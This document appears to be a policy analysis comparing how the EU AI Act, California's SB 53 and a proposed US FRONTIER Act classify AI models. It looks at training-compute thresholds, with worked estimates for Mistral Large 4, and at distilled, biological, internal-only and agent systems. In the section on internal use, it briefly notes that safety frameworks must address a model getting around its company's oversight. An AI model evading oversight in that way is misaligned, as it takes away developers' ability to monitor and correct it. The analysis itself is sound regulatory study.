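| Agent built on another company's model | The model counts, but the agent does not | The model counts, and the agent comes under the rules for AI systems | Duties fall only on the model's developer | Duties fall only on the model's developer |

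### Mistral Large 4

A model's size is a poor guide to its legal status. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about a trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 49 billion of them on each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter, training it takes about 2.9 × 10^11 operations per token.

The number of training tokens is unknown. The next table shows what different numbers would mean for the pre-training run.

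| Training tokens | Pre-training compute | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6 trillion, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 4.6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 34 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | At the threshold | Below |
| 36 trillion, as for Qwen3-8B | 1.1 × 10^25 | Just above | Below |
| 71 trillion | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 340 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | Above | At the threshold |

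Using the total number of parameters by mistake would make the compute estimate about 20 times too high. With 15.6 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 9.4 × 10^25, just below California's threshold, but the model's pre-training actually took less than half the EU figure.

In the EU, the answer could depend on what Mistral did after pre-training. If it used 30 trillion tokens, pre-training took 8.8 × 10^24 operations, which is 1.2 × 10^24 short of the 10^25 threshold. Reinforcement learning and generating private synthetic data could fill that gap, because both count towards the total. Together they would have to equal about 13 per cent of pre-training, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler already knew of a large model for which the figure was about 14 per cent.

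The Commission allows providers' compute estimates to be wrong by up to 30 per cent. If Mistral trained its model on between about 26 and 49 trillion tokens, its estimate of pre-training compute could be on one side of the threshold and the true figure on the other.

Mistral Large 4's training compute can't be inferred from Mistral's earlier models. Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2, both with low precision. It based the first figure on the reported training cost and a cloud company's prices. Mistral Large 4 would need 71 trillion tokens to match the estimate for Mistral Large 2 through pre-training alone, so it may have taken less compute despite having far more parameters.

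The American texts are easier to apply. If Mistral pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens, it would have had to use more than eight times as much compute on later training as on pre-training to reach 10^26 operations. Without a model above that threshold, it is not a frontier developer under California's definition, whatever its revenue.

Training compute below 10^25 operations would not completely exempt Mistral from the EU's rules on systemic risk. It would still have to notify the Commission if its model matched the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or its number of business users.

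### Between 10^25 and 10^26

Most differences in how the EU and American texts classify models come from the tenfold difference in their thresholds. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with numerical estimates of training compute, 23 used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. All 23 would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities in the EU if their providers offered them there, and none would count as a frontier model in California.

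The four Chinese models on the list that have estimates are all in this range, from Huawei's Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25 to Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25. No DeepSeek model is among the 33, consistent with Singer and Phillips-Robins' statement that DeepSeek's latest models in October 2025 were below the California threshold. A newer Chinese model could have used much more compute.

The developer's nationality makes less difference. Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The European Commission counts downloads as placing a model on the market, so a Chinese developer that lets Europeans download its weights is normally a provider. SB 53's definition has no geographical limit either. If the Chinese model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train,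 its developer would be a frontier developer in California, and a large one if it belonged to a group with enough revenue. However, collecting a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the United States could be difficult.

The same gap could affect flagship American models. If an American company managed to train the world's best model with 8 × 10^25 operations, it would have the full duties for that model in the EU and none in California, even if it earned $50 billion a year.

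The distilled model in the table is below both compute thresholds. It would need five times as much compute to reach the EU's and 50 times as much to reach California's. If the same company made the parent and the distilled version, the Commission might treat both as one model. The FRONTIER Act's safety framework, however, only has to apply to "each frontier model", so the developer could leave the smaller version out. Of the four definitions, only the Bletchley wording and the EU's capability condition could cover a distilled model just because it is as capable as the leading models.

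### Biological design models

The EU and American compute thresholds would exclude today's biological models, but the definitions would exclude them even without a threshold. Epoch AI searched for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. The biological model xTrimoPGLM, which Hooker discusses, took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, about a seventeenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of California's.

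A protein-design model trained with 10^27 operations would still fall outside all three legal texts, because it is neither a general-purpose model nor a foundation model. The Commission could not designate it, and the Commerce Secretary could not suspend it under the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act. Both American texts include help with biological weapons in their definitions of catastrophic risk, but they cover such help from chatbots and leave out tools built specifically for biological design.

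Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not help, and it would cover many unrelated models. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23, most of which had nothing to do with biology. A separate category like the one in Biden's executive order could cover biological models without covering the rest.

The classification is less clear when a company starts from a general model. Suppose it downloads one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^24 to train it further on DNA and protein sequences. SB 53 counts the original run, so the total is above 10^26, but the result may not still be a foundation model. It was trained on broad data and may still be able to write a poem, but the company's version is not obviously "designed for generality of output". The act does not specify whether the original developer's design or the later company's design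 counts. Two biological tools with the same abilities could therefore have a different status because one was built from a general model.

### Models that stay inside the company

The American texts attach duties to training a model, while the EU attaches them mainly to placing it on the market. A model that only its developer's staff use can therefore create duties under the American texts but not under EU law.

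California requires no transparency report for an unreleased model, but a large frontier developer's safety framework must cover internal use. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that before a company uses a frontier model extensively internally, the framework must describe how the company has assessed and reduced the risks and why it considers those measures adequate. The framework must also address the possibility that the model will get around the company's oversight.

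The U.S. House of Representatives' bill would similarly require a large frontier developer to use its risk assessments to decide whether to "internally utilize" a model, as well as whether to release it. The bill appears to cover unreleased models, although a company might argue otherwise because the bill defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The provision on internal use would have little purpose if models used only inside a company were exempt, and US courts have long read "commerce" broadly.

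The EU's AI Act may apply to a model that a company uses only internally, depending on what the staff do with it and where, because the European Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market. The Act probably applies if engineers use the model to write software that the company sells in Europe. If researchers in California only study the model, it probably falls under the Act's exclusion for research.

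Using a model to help develop its successor is harder to classify. It is research, but it is also part of making a product the company intends to sell, and the model may do real work on the company's computers for months. The Commission's answers do not mention this case.

A company's intentions also matter before training, because the Commission expects early notice of models that are going to be placed on the EU market. A company that plans to keep its model in California could reasonably decide that it has nothing to report.

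Epoch AI counts only models that somebody has publicly revealed. It thinks the largest models at any time are likely to be publicly known, though often some time after training. Until then, a company could use a model internally without it appearing in any public count.

### Rich laboratories with little revenue

If the laboratory in the table offered its model in the EU, it would have the same duties as the largest companies, because the EU's definition does not depend on revenue.

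It would fall in the lightest tier under both American texts. Its spending would be high enough for the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers, but its revenue of $30 million over three years would be below the $50 million minimum.

The two American tests differ more once the laboratory starts selling. Suppose it begins to earn $20 million a month in March 2028, and that the FRONTIER Act has been in force for more than a year. On 1 May, its revenue over the preceding 36 months is about $68 million, including about $28 million from before March. It becomes a large frontier developer that day and needs a safety framework and an auditor within 90 days. Under California's test, its revenue of about $200 million in 2028 and $240 million in 2029 keeps it in the lighter tier throughout, although it has spent billions on AI and may have one of the best models in the world.

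Fewer rules apply to a laboratory that has almost no revenue and has not released its model. If its staff use the model only for research in the United States, the EU AI Act probably does not apply. Both American texts would require it to report critical incidents, but neither would require it to publish anything until it released a model.

It is unclear whether any existing laboratory fits this description. Private companies seldom publish full accounts, so outsiders could find a laboratory's revenue tier as hard to determine as its compute.

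### Agents built on another company's model

An agent usually consists of a model and software that lets it use tools, remember earlier steps and act for long periods. Different companies may supply these parts, but CSIS notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on the model's developer, whereas SB 1047 would also have put duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

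The FRONTIER Act would treat the same new feature differently depending on who added it. If the developer gives the flagship model control of a web browser, and the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the bill counts the change as a "substantial modification" and requires another transparency report. If a start-up writes the software that lets the model control a browser, nobody has to publish a report. The U.S. House text also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not "materially contribute" to the harm. After a serious incident, the developer could blame the start-up's software, and the start-up would have no duties under the bill.

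The European Commission treats an agent as an AI system that typically contains a general-purpose model. Under EU rules, the model's provider must consider how people might use the model in agents when it assesses systemic risks. The start-up must follow the rules for AI systems, which prohibit harmful manipulation, require it to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and add duties for high-risk uses. These rules depend on what the agent does, so the start-up does not take on the duties for systemic risk just because its agent can do more than the model alone.

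Even in the EU, two similar agents can have different supervisors. According to Mondaq, the AI Office oversees an agent if the same company, or another in its group, also made the underlying model. National authorities oversee most of the others. The AI Office would therefore supervise the flagship developer's own agent, while a national authority that may know much less about the underlying model would supervise the start-up's.

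As worded, the FRONTIER Act might make a start-up a frontier developer if it fine-tuned an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if the fine-tuning changed little. A start-up that wrote software to let the model work unsupervised for a week, without changing its weights, would not become one, although its product might be far more capable.
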